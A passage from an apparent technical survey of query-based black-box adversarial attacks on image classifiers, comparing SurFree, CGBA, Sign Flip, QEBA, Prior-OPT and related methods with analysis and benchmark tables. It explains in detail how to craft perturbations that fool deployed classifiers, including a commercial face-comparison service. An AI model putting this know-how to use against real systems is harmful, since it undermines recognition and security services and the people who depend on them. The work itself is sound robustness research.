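Over many rounds, the random parts of the estimates partly cancel in m while the useful parts add up. The query count per round is similar to Sign-OPT's. The attack needs one value of f at the look-ahead direction and another to measure the slope, so a round with 200 signs takes about 240 queries.

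At T = 40 rounds, or roughly 10,000 queries, the proved rate of 1/T² for idealised ARS-OPT is 0.0006, and Sign-OPT's rate of (ln T)/T is 0.09. There are two reasons not to expect such a large gap in practice.

One problem is that the proof assumes f, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction, is smooth and convex. Convexity means that the value at the midpoint between any two points is never above the average of their values. The distance can't satisfy this unless it is the same in every direction. For example, if f(θ₁) = 4 and f(θ₂) = 6, making θ₂ a million times longer leaves its value at 6, because f ignores length. The midpoint between θ₁ and the stretched θ₂ points almost exactly along θ₂, so its value is close to 6 if f is continuous, but convexity requires 5 or less.

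The theorem could still approximately describe the end of an attack. If the boundary is flat and the attack changes only the component of θ perpendicular to the normal, f is convex, but this is a restricted version of the problem.

The other reason is that the 1/T² hides the dimension. With the most favourable constants, the proved bound limits the remaining excess of f over its minimum to

1 / (1 + (T·E[γ²])²/4)

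of the starting excess, where E[γ²] is the expected squared cosine of one estimate. With 200 signs on a 224×224 image, E[γ²] is about 0.00085. It would take about 2,400 rounds, or more than half a million queries, to guarantee that the excess had halved. At 10,000 queries the guaranteed improvement is about 0.03%.

Sign-OPT's original theorem doesn't assume convexity, but it is no more informative at these budgets. It guarantees only that the gradient of f becomes small, up to an error proportional to d/√Q, where Q is the number of signs per estimate. With 200 signs, d/√Q is about 10,600, and more rounds don't reduce it.

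Momentum therefore has to be judged by experiment, and Sign-OPT is a natural comparison because it uses the same kind of estimate. The untargeted results were mixed, but in targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT nearly stalled. Its mean perturbation size was 21.8 after 15,000 queries and 20.0 after 20,000, compared with 9.1 and 7.0 for ARS-OPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead lowers the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. If so, their theorem doesn't cover this benefit, because it assumes a convex function, which has no local minimum worse than its global one.

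## Attacks that spend no queries on estimating a gradient

HopSkipJumpAttack uses most of a small query budget on probes that estimate the gradient but don't shrink the perturbation. Maho and colleagues argued that the number of probes per estimate hardly affects the attack's speed, because smaller batches give worse directions but allow more moves. Their own attack, SurFree (2021), therefore uses no such probes. It tries random directions and uses geometry to shrink the perturbation as much as possible with each one.

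This idea is older than attacks on neural networks. Starting in 1997, researchers tried to remove hidden watermarks from images by querying detectors that returned only yes or no. Maho and colleagues note that those attacks used boundary searches and gradient estimates, and that the last of them, from 2007, used random directions instead.

### SurFree's circle

Let x be the original image, b the current image on the decision boundary, R the distance between them, and u the unit vector from x to b. One iteration of SurFree goes as follows.

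1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, at right angles to u and to as many as 100 recent directions. Together, x, b and v define a plane.
2. For an angle θ, the candidate image is x + R cos θ · (cos θ · u + sin θ · v). Query the candidates at 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, and stop at the first success.
3. After a success, run a binary search of at most 10 queries for the largest angle that still works. That candidate becomes the new b.
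4. If all six candidates fail, drop v and make the test angles 2% smaller. After a success, make them 2% larger.

The candidate at angle θ lies at distance R cos θ from the original, so an angle of 30 degrees cuts the perturbation by 13% and an angle of 10 degrees cuts it by 1.5%. The 2% adjustments cancel out when about half the directions succeed.

All the candidates lie on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to b. If the boundary is flat, it crosses the plane in a straight line through b, and the best image in the plane is the point on that line nearest to x. The segments from this point to x and to b meet at a right angle. Any point that forms a right angle with the two ends of a diameter lies on the circle, so the best image does too.

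The attacker doesn't know the angle ψ at which it lies. But a candidate on the circle succeeds exactly when

sin θ · sin(ψ − θ) ≥ 0,

which means that θ must lie between 0 and ψ. Every smaller angle on the correct side works and every larger one fails, so a binary search finds ψ. Candidates on the other side of u always fail, which is why SurFree has to find the sign first.

Real boundaries curve, so Maho and colleagues also tried fitting a parabola through three boundary points. On handwritten digits, this slowed the attack down because it needed two extra binary searches. Skipping the binary search and accepting the first successful angle was competitive only at the beginning of the attack.

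### The comparison on 350 images

Maho and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, all the attacks started from the same image. The table gives the share of photographs with a perturbation under the size limit.

| Attack | Size 10, 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 | Size 5, 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
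| GeoDA | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| QEBA | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| SurFree | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

SurFree led in every case, but at the stricter limit it was only three or four photographs ahead of QEBA after 1,000 queries. Its advantage in mean perturbation size was clearest in the first 750 queries. QEBA had the smallest mean from about 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 the means were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJumpAttack (with batches starting at 10 probes) and 4.63 for GeoDA.

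### Why QEBA overtakes SurFree

On a flat boundary, each random direction SurFree tries raises the squared cosine between the attack's direction and the boundary normal by 1/d on average, if the search in the resulting plane is perfect. Estimating the normal from q probes gives a squared cosine of about 0.64·q/d with the true normal. One random direction thus gains about as much as 1.6 probes, but SurFree uses six queries on a direction that fails and usually several on one that succeeds. By this calculation, estimating the normal should make better use of queries from the start.

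SurFree probably leads early for several reasons. Its rivals have to complete a batch of queries before they can shrink the perturbation at all. Far from the original image, the boundary's curvature also quickly makes a carefully estimated normal out of date, while SurFree uses few queries on any one direction. Some of the lead comes from the patterns SurFree uses to build its directions, since it stayed ahead for only about 800 queries with the full-image frequency patterns that QEBA and GeoDA use. Closer to the original, the flat-boundary calculation becomes more accurate, and good estimates of the normal are worth the queries they take.

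HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA both estimate the normal and were still behind SurFree after 10,000 queries, so estimating it isn't enough by itself. HopSkipJumpAttack makes its estimates in all 150,528 dimensions, and GeoDA discards its previous direction in every iteration. QEBA's final images often keep the label of the random starting image, and Maho and colleagues found that the attack sometimes settles far from the best solution as a result.

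### Triangle Attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, also search random planes, but they don't return to the boundary after each step. The original image, the current image and the candidate form a triangle. If β is the angle at the original and α the angle at the candidate, the law of sines gives

new size / old size = sin(α + β) / sin α.

When α is 90 degrees, this ratio is cos β and the candidate lies on SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack starts with α at 90 degrees and keeps it within 5.7 degrees of that value. It increases α after a success, which makes the next perturbation smaller but more likely to fail, and reduces α slightly after a failure.

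The attack tests one angle on each side and abandons the plane if both fail, so a failed plane takes two queries instead of SurFree's six. After a success, it tries to enlarge β in at most two halving steps, then moves to the next plane. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a boundary search to each iteration, the success rate fell.

Within 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack brought 40% of 200 images under a perturbation size of 3.9 on ResNet-101, compared with 27% for the best earlier attack. It stalls with more queries, and on ResNet-18 it never got more than about 60% of the images under that limit, even with a budget of 10,000.

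Triangle Attack stalls because it never tests a β below 11.25 degrees. When the boundary is flat, a candidate with such a large β can succeed only if the best direction in the plane is at least 5.6 degrees from the current one. In 150,528 dimensions, the angle between these directions is typically about 7 degrees when the perturbation is 50 times the minimum distance, but only 1.5 degrees when it is 10 times the minimum. Triangle Attack works in a low-frequency subspace, where the angles are larger but shrink in the same way. SurFree avoids this problem by reducing its test angles.

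Wang, Zhang and colleagues fixed the stall by switching to QEBA's gradient estimates after 2,000 queries. The combined attack succeeded on 95% of images with 7,000 queries, while the best of the other attacks reached 92% with 9,000. This is good evidence that gradient estimates are worth the queries they use late in an attack, because the same attack stalled without them.

### A semicircle with an estimated normal

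Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, reject the claim that skipping the gradient estimate saves queries. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that CGBA searches along the same arc as SurFree but chooses the plane differently. SurFree uses a random direction, while CGBA estimates the normal from a batch of probes that starts at 30 and grows with the square root of the iteration number.

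On the arc, CGBA tests angles of 45, 67.5, 78.75 degrees and so on until the model classifies the image correctly, then runs a binary search between that point and the current image. Every point on the arc is closer to the original than the current image is, so the perturbation can't grow. GeoDA searches in a straight line along the estimated normal, which doesn't guarantee this and may miss a narrow misclassified region.

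The arc also preserves progress from earlier iterations. Suppose the current direction and the new estimate each have a cosine of 0.02 with the normal and are nearly at right angles to each other. On a flat boundary, GeoDA would follow the estimate alone and stay at 50 times the minimum distance. The best point on CGBA's arc combines the two directions and is at about 35 times the minimum.

Reza and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 photographs and recorded median perturbation sizes. The last column gives the estimated query count at which the median falls below 5.

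| Untargeted attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Passes 5 at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 3,900 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 10,800 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 1,400 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 2.67 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1,400 |

SurFree passed 5 at about 2,300 queries in the same test. Triangle Attack's perturbation was less than half the size of HopSkipJumpAttack's after 1,000 queries but more than twice its size after 20,000.

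CGBA's lead over SurFree supports the flat-boundary calculation. If a search along the arc takes six queries, a 30-probe estimate plus a search gains about three times as much squared cosine per query as a random direction plus a search. But whether the estimate is good enough depends on the number of dimensions. In a smaller test with 100 photographs, Reza and colleagues let both attacks use 56% of the frequency patterns. CGBA was behind SurFree after 1,000 queries (10.49 against 8.93, where lower is better) and ahead after 2,500 (4.09 against 4.79). So skipping the estimate can still help when few queries are allowed and the search space is large.

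For targeted attacks, the misclassified region is often narrow with a strongly curved boundary, judging by the five pairs of images for which Reza and colleagues plotted it, so a large turn leaves the region. CGBA-H starts with half the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, and keeps halving it until a candidate succeeds. It then searches for the boundary along a straight line towards the original image. Its median perturbation for targeted attacks falls below 5 at about 17,000 queries, when CGBA's is still above 5 and HopSkipJumpAttack's is above 7.

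A better starting point also helps. Reza and colleagues compared 50 pictures of the target class and started from the one in whose direction the boundary was closest. This took roughly 110 extra queries and reduced the starting distance from about 85 to below 55.

### Random changes and evolution

Some attacks use even less geometry. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) changes the current direction at random and, like RayS, uses one query to check whether the boundary is closer in the new direction, but it requires the boundary to be closer by at least a set fraction, about 2.5% at first. If the check succeeds, the attack searches for the boundary, using the sizes of past improvements to split the interval at a likely value instead of the midpoint. After 1,000 queries on 100 ImageNet photographs, its mean perturbation size was 8.15, compared with 10.70 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 34.22 for the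 Boundary Attack.

Evolutionary attacks also make random changes, but adapt the distribution they draw them from. The Evolutionary Attack of 2019 is a simple version of CMA-ES, a general optimisation method. CMA-ES normally draws a population from a Gaussian distribution, ranks its members and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. The Evolutionary Attack uses only one altered image per generation.

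Testing every image in a population takes many queries. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) reduces that number with an attack called DACES, which typically draws 23 images per generation. The attacker can compute each image's distance from the original without a query, so DACES sorts the images by distance and at first queries only the nearest. If the model mislabels that one, it probably mislabels the others too, because they are farther away. Once the model labels the nearest image correctly, DACES queries about six images per generation, and it queries all 23 when most of those six are labeled correctly. DACES can therefore run 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

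DACES also finds its starting point differently, by drawing images around the original photograph and widening the distribution until one fools the classifier.

In Duwe and colleagues' tests with 200 photographs per network, DACES had the smallest median perturbation on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 above 3,000 queries, and Triangle Attack had the smallest below that. CGBA-H was best on VGG-16 from 2,000 queries and on a vision transformer at every budget. The ResNet ranking is doubtful because the CGBA-H runs on ResNet-50 may not have worked properly. The area under CGBA-H's curve of median perturbation size against queries was about nine times what Reza and colleagues' results imply for the same network and budget.

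### Under an L∞ limit, only the signs matter

An L∞ limit of ε lets each pixel value change independently by up to ε. Let S be the margin, which is positive when the attack succeeds, and let g be its gradient. A small perturbation with components Δ_i changes S by about Σ g_i Δ_i. This sum is largest when every Δ_i is +ε or −ε, with the same sign as g_i. The attacker can therefore change every pixel value by the full ε and search only for the signs.

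This leaves 2^d directions, as *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021) notes. Searching them is more effective than searching the rest of the allowed region. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared random guesses on CIFAR-10 in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (2020). Full-size changes with random signs fooled the classifier 43.0% of the time, compared with 18.2% for random points within the limit.

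RayS, by Chen and Gu, starts by brightening every pixel equally. It then tries sign flips in a fixed order, first on each half of the list of pixel values, then on each quarter, each eighth and so on. The first five levels contain only 62 blocks in total. Large blocks work because the gradient often has similar values at neighbouring pixels. RayS has no step size to tune.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' Sign Flip Attack chooses its flips at random. Each iteration takes two queries.

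1. Add a small random change to every pixel value and clip the perturbation to a slightly smaller L∞ size. Keep the result if the attack still succeeds.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, initially about 0.1% of them. Keep the result if the attack still succeeds.

Flipping keeps the perturbation the same size, but it can move the image deeper into the misclassified region and make the next reduction possible. On CIFAR-10, removing this step cut the untargeted success rate from 95.4% to 9.1%. On ImageNet, the attack draws its changes on a grid with half the image's width and height and scales them up, so each flip affects a small patch.

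Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.031, allowing 20,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The medians cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 96.1% | 2,883 | 84.5% | 41,205 |
| Evolutionary Attack (L2 version) | 65.7% | 2,578 | 9.6% | 20,435 |
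| Sign Flip Attack | 98.2% | 1,288 | 99.3% | 19,380 |

Sign Flip needed less than half as many queries as HopSkipJumpAttack for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Unlike RayS, it can start from a picture of the target class, which makes targeted attacks possible. Without the coarser grid, its untargeted median was 1,570 queries, so most of its advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack on this network came from searching over signs.

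### Are sign-flipping attacks free of gradients?

RayS never computes an estimate of the gradient, but its queries do reveal information about it. Take an image on the boundary whose perturbation has signs s_i and L∞ size r. Flipping the signs in a block B changes the margin by about

−2r · Σ g_i s_i, summed over the pixel values in B.

The label after the flip therefore shows whether this sum is positive or negative. Sign-OPT gets the same kind of information about a random direction, and SurFree's sign test gives the sign of the normal's component along v. These attacks do not collect a batch of answers before they move, but each answer still provides one bit of information about a slope.

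The DPAttack paper, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, turns this connection into a theory by treating sign flipping as a way to approximate the signs of the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly. It proves that RayS's final signs s agree with the gradient's to at least this degree:

(1/d) · Σ s_i · sign(g_i) ≥ (mean |g_i| / largest |g_i|) · (1 − error).

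The left side is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random signs. The error term adds up the losses from choosing blocks worse than the best available. The guarantee is weak if a few pixels dominate the gradient. For instance, if the largest component is 100 times the mean, the guaranteed agreement is only 0.01, even with no errors. Measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs are stronger evidence, since the agreement between RayS's direction and the true gradient signs rose as the attack progressed.

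An attack doesn't need the sign of every component of the gradient. The paper cites earlier results in which correct signs for the largest 20–30% of components were enough for success rates above 70%.

DPAttack is designed to start with more of the signs correct. It generates noise with the same mix of frequencies as the photograph and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.53 for RayS's uniform brightening. So half the images start near or within the 0.05 limit, which helps explain DPAttack's median of 39 queries on that network.

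The starting signs form runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. DPAttack flips whole runs and groups of runs, which the paper calls pattern-driven optimisation. With frequency blocks of 8×8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 units to search instead of 150,528. The next table shows success rates within 500 queries on a vision transformer when the starting direction and the search method are varied separately.

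| Starting direction | ADBA's equal blocks | Pattern-driven groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Frequency-based noise | 75.5% | 85.5% |

Neither change helped by itself in this test. Uniform brightening has no runs to follow, and equal blocks cut through the runs in the frequency-based noise.

The paper's theoretical explanation of this advantage is less convincing. It assumes that the true gradient signs form coherent blocks, but the paper's own measurements show that the strongest components of the gradient change sign almost from pixel to pixel in convolutional networks. The predicted query count depends on how many runs overlap each block. With blocks of about one pixel, that number is necessarily about one, so measuring it is a weak test of whether the runs match the gradient.

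The advantage also shrinks on networks trained to resist attacks. Against one such ImageNet classifier, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% and 50.5% of 200 images within 1,000 queries, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS.

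## Searching fewer dimensions and borrowing directions from other models

Signed random probes are already close to the best an attacker can do without knowing anything about the boundary normal, so large reductions in queries have to come from prior knowledge. Some attacks assume that the normal is mostly a smooth pattern and try only smooth perturbations. Others take directions from a surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker can compute without querying the target.

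### What a smaller search space saves

Suppose an attack draws all its probes from a search subspace with m dimensions, and the subspace holds a share s of the normal's squared length. The probes reveal only the part of the normal inside the subspace. The cosine formula applies to that part with m in place of d, so after q probes the squared cosine between the estimate and the whole normal is about

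γ² ≈ s · 2q / (πm).

Without the restriction it is about 2q/(πd). For the same small cosine, the number of probes therefore falls by a factor of

d·s / m.

A random subspace holds a share of about m/d of the normal, so this factor is about 1. The attacker gains only if the subspace holds a larger share.

Restricting the search to a subspace also limits how small the perturbation can get. The best direction inside the subspace is the projection of the boundary's normal onto it, and the cosine of the angle between the two is √s. If the boundary is flat and the minimum distance to it is D, the perturbation can't be smaller than D/√s.

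The next table works this out for m = 3×56×56 = 9,408, a sixteenth of a 224×224 image's dimensions.

| Search space | Probes fall by a factor of | Probes to reach 10 times the minimum distance | Smallest possible perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 | 2,400 | D |
| Subspace with s = 0.25 | 4 | 590 | 2 D |
| Subspace with s = 0.5 | 8 | 300 | 1.4 D |

The middle row shows the more realistic of the two subspaces. Li and colleagues found that subspaces of this size captured up to half of the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length.

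The floor on the perturbation hardly matters at ordinary query budgets. If the minimum distance is 0.12, roughly the value for ResNet-50, a share of 0.25 keeps the perturbation above 0.24, about a twentieth of the common limit of 5. An attack on the full image would need about 59,000 probes to get that close.

### Three subspaces for QEBA

QEBA runs the same loop as HopSkipJumpAttack and changes only where the probes come from. Li and colleagues tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions.

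- **Upsampled noise.** Draw noise on a 56×56 grid for each colour and enlarge it to 224×224 by interpolation, so that neighbouring pixels change together.
- **Low frequencies.** Write the image as a sum of wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, and keep only the slowest quarter in each direction.
- **Principal components.** Compute gradients on five other networks for 280,000 images and keep the 9,408 directions that best account for them.

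Their theorem puts the expected cosine at no more than c·√s·√(B/m) for B perpendicular probes, where c lies between 2/π and 1. The expected cosine reaches this value as the probe length δ approaches zero. For longer probes, they prove a lower limit, which is the same value multiplied by

2 · (1 − (Lδ / 2‖∇S‖)²)^((m−1)/2) − 1.

As before, L limits how quickly the gradient ∇S of the margin changes. Because m is in the exponent, an attacker who searches a sixteenth of the dimensions can use probes about four times as long with the same guarantee. QEBA nevertheless keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's probe length.

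The next table gives the success rates of their targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 over 50 pairs of photographs. The limits on mean squared error are converted to L2 sizes.

| Attack | Size 12.3, 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 | Size 3.9, 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 16% | 50% | 84% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| QEBA, upsampled noise | 40% | 74% | 98% | 8% | 32% | 70% |
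| QEBA, low frequencies | 42% | 76% | 96% | 6% | 30% | 66% |
| QEBA, principal components | 36% | 74% | 98% | 4% | 20% | 68% |

Each pair of photographs counts for two percentage points, so the three subspaces are about equally good. The principal components take far more computation and bring no visible benefit. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions in 150,528 dimensions.

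HopSkipJumpAttack needs 10,000 queries to get half the pairs under 12.3, and QEBA with upsampled noise needs about 6,500. At the stricter limit, QEBA reaches HopSkipJumpAttack's final 28% in a little under half the queries. Both savings are well short of the factor of 4 that the formula gives for s = 0.25. Targeted attacks start far from the original, where the boundary's curvature limits how much a better estimate helps. The boundary searches also take as many queries as before.

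The choice of subspace may matter more outside ImageNet. Li and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-comparison service, with one pair of photographs. After 6,147 queries, the perturbation size was about 47 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 43 with upsampled noise and 20 with low frequencies. But one pair is too few to establish which subspace is best.

### ARS-OPT with and without a subspace

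Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using the same attack, ARS-OPT, on the full image and in a 3×56×56 subspace. After 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on Inception-v4, the mean perturbation size was 9.30 on the full image and 3.92 in the subspace. On Swin Transformer, it was 7.21 and 3.99.

These ratios give a rough estimate of the share s. On a flat boundary, the squared ratio of the two sizes should equal d·s/m. The squared ratio is 5.6 on Inception-v4, where d/m is 28.5, and 3.3 on Swin, where d/m is 16. This gives an s of about 0.2 for both networks, close to Li and colleagues' 0.25.

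The saving in queries is smaller than these squared ratios. The subspace version reduced the perturbation to 9.30 on Inception-v4 after about 4,600 queries and to 7.21 on Swin after about 5,800, which is 2.2 and 1.7 times fewer queries than the full-image version needed. ARS-OPT's perturbations shrink faster than the flat-boundary formula predicts, so the full-image version catches up sooner.

### The type of pattern matters more than the number of dimensions

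SurFree draws random directions instead of estimating the normal, but searching a subspace helps it for the same reason. Random directions from a good subspace have a larger average component along the normal. Maho and colleagues tested different sources for these directions in attacks on a ResNet-18.

Some versions use waves that extend over the whole picture. Others use JPEG's block transform, which divides the picture into 8×8-pixel squares and describes each square by its own 64 patterns.

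| Source of directions | Patterns kept | Mean size after 100 queries | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pixel values | all | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Full-frame waves | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| Full-frame waves | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| 8×8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8×8 blocks | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8×8 blocks, matched to the photograph | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |

Keeping a quarter of the patterns leaves about 37,600 dimensions with either transform, but the mean perturbation size after 1,000 queries is more than twice as large with full-frame waves as with blocks. Searching only a quarter of the full-frame waves is even worse than searching every dimension.

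Maho and colleagues expect a smaller subspace to speed up an attack but leave it with a larger final perturbation. This doesn't explain the 21.23, because that version was already behind after 100 queries, when every version's perturbation was still far larger than any plausible final value. For the formula to explain it, the full-frame quarter would have to hold less than 25% of the squared gradient. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that, on the same type of network, subspaces a quarter as large could hold that much. The cause remains unclear, but an attacker evidently can't assume that fewer dimensions are better.

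The method in the last row of the table also uses the content of the photograph. SurFree makes each block pattern stronger where the photograph already contains more of it, which also hides the changes in existing texture. This weighting helps most in the first 100 queries.

### Bayesian optimisation with 1,000 queries

In a small enough subspace, an attacker can keep a statistical model of the whole search. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues did this in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), using grids of 5×5 to 18×18 numbers per colour. The largest has 972 dimensions across three colours.

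1. Query five random perturbations within the size limit.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the outcome for every untested perturbation and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Query the perturbation with the highest expected improvement, and update the model. Repeat until the label is wrong or the budget runs out.

For L2 attacks, the grid controls low-frequency waves. For L∞ attacks, it is a small image that the attack enlarges by repeating pixels.

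Unlike most decision-based attacks, this one starts from the original photograph and searches within the limit for any wrong label. Until it finds one, every query returns the same answer, so the attack's model records only where attempts have failed, and the search moves to untried regions.

Here are the success rates within 1,000 untargeted queries on ResNet-50, by L2 limit.

| Attack | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 20 |
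|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Sign-OPT with low frequencies | 14.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

Shukla and colleagues report that their attack also needs far fewer queries than Sign-OPT, an average of 64 at size 5 compared with 843. Both averages exclude failed attacks. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries raises the averages to about 810 and 980, so their attack needs about 17% fewer.

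Much of the gain comes from the subspace. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the low-frequency patterns with random vectors, the success rate at size 20 fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. They didn't compare the Gaussian process with random draws from the same subspace, so its contribution is unknown.

Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, the Bayesian optimisation attack succeeded on 67.5% of images, with an average of 46 queries per success. In the DPAttack paper's tests, RayS succeeded on 89.5% within 1,000 queries, on the same type of network and under the same limit but with different images. Bayesian optimisation seems to succeed quickly on easy images and make little progress on the rest.

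### What a borrowed direction is worth

Classifiers trained on similar photographs often have similar decision boundaries, so a surrogate model's gradient can point roughly along the target's boundary normal. Let α be the cosine of the angle between these two directions. By the cosine formula, a surrogate gradient with α = 0.05 is as accurate as an estimate from about 600 random probes on a 224×224 image, and one with α = 0.1 is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400. The attacker doesn't know α in advance, so they have to decide how much to rely on the surrogate.

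The Biased Boundary Attack (2019) adds a surrogate model's gradient, smooth noise and a mask that favours certain regions of the image to the random steps of the Boundary Attack. SQBA (2024) combines a surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate. CISA (2023) also uses a surrogate. It was the best decision-based attack in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, although it is debatable whether it should be ranked with attacks that don't use a surrogate.

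Ma and colleagues point out that all three attacks use a surrogate weight chosen by experiment. Their attack, Prior-OPT, measures the weight for every gradient estimate. It is a form of ray search, so it needs the gradient of f(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ. With one surrogate, it estimates this gradient as follows.

1. Find the distance at which the surrogate's label changes along θ. Hold that distance fixed and compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to θ. Ma and colleagues prove that this is parallel to the gradient of the surrogate's own f. Scale it to length 1 and call it p.
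2. Draw random directions and make them perpendicular to p and to each other.
3. Combine the random directions as Sign-OPT does, with one query to the target for each, and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
4. Measure the actual slopes of f along p and v, using boundary searches on the target.
5. Multiply each of the two directions by its slope and add them.

The result is the projection of the true gradient onto the plane that contains p and v. If the surrogate's direction is useless, its measured slope is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the result.

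Because p and v are perpendicular, their squared cosines add up. With q directions in total, including the surrogate's, the expected value is

E[γ²] = α² + (1 − α²) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1) / (d − 1).

The first term is the surrogate's contribution, and the second is what the random directions recover from the rest of the gradient. For q = 200 and α = 0.1, the cosine is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for Sign-OPT. Each additional surrogate adds another squared cosine, after the attack removes its overlap with the earlier surrogates.

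Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, which skips the slope measurements and gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as each random one. In this example, the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient is about 0.04. Even a perfect surrogate would raise it only to 1/√200, or about 0.07, because the surrogate's direction would be combined with 199 equally weighted random ones.

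### A surrogate has to resemble the target

The next table gives estimates, based on Ma and colleagues' results, of how many queries Prior-OPT needs in untargeted attacks to bring its mean perturbation size below 12.3. The first surrogate model is always ResNet-50. The second is SENet-154, another convolutional network, when the target is ResNet-101, and ConViT, a vision transformer, for the other targets.

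| Target | No surrogate (Sign-OPT) | One surrogate | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4,200 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| ViT | 4,300 | 4,300 | 1,900 | – |
| GC ViT | 6,300 | 4,900 | 3,200 | 1,900 |
| Swin Transformer | 8,100 | 7,400 | 3,600 | 2,000 |

Using ResNet-50 as a surrogate cuts the number of queries needed to attack ResNet-101, a close relative, by almost two thirds, but does not reduce the number for ViT. Adding ConViT as a surrogate cuts the query counts for ViT and Swin by about half. Further surrogates help little against ResNet-101 because ResNet-50 is already so similar to it.

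On ViT, a poor surrogate eventually makes the attack worse. With ResNet-50 alone, Prior-OPT did better than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3) but worse after 10,000 (5.20 against 4.57). In theory, any surrogate with a cosine above about 0.002 should improve the estimate, but that calculation leaves out the extra boundary searches, which use queries whether or not the surrogate helps. The surrogate's cosine probably also falls during the attack, because once the perturbation has moved as far as the surrogate's directions can take it, the remaining gradient is nearly perpendicular to them.

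A surrogate can still help when its architecture differs from the target's, though. When Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP's vision transformer, Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, had a 19.4% success rate after 10,000 queries. Prior-OPT reached 51.4% with the convolutional ResNet-50 as its surrogate, 58.9% with ConViT, and 73.4% with both. CLIP learned from captioned images, so surrogates can also help when their training data differs from the target's.

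### Large budgets and targeted attacks

Xu and colleagues tested most of these methods on Inception-v4, using one or two surrogates of related design. PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with surrogates, and the suffix -S marks versions restricted to the 3×56×56 subspace. The values are mean perturbation sizes. (SQBA works only for untargeted attacks.)

| Attack | Surrogates | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 queries | 20,000 |
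|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 1 | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
| SQBA | 1 | 19.03 | 7.42 | – | – |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 1 | 42.40 | 5.84 | 55.42 | 11.66 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 2 | 37.10 | 4.20 | 49.37 | 10.77 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 18.13 | 4.03 | 49.84 | 19.80 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 42.63 | 17.98 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
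| PARS-OPT | 1 | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 1 | 19.55 | 3.54 | 55.18 | 7.84 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 2 | 20.52 | 3.45 | 55.28 | 8.33 |

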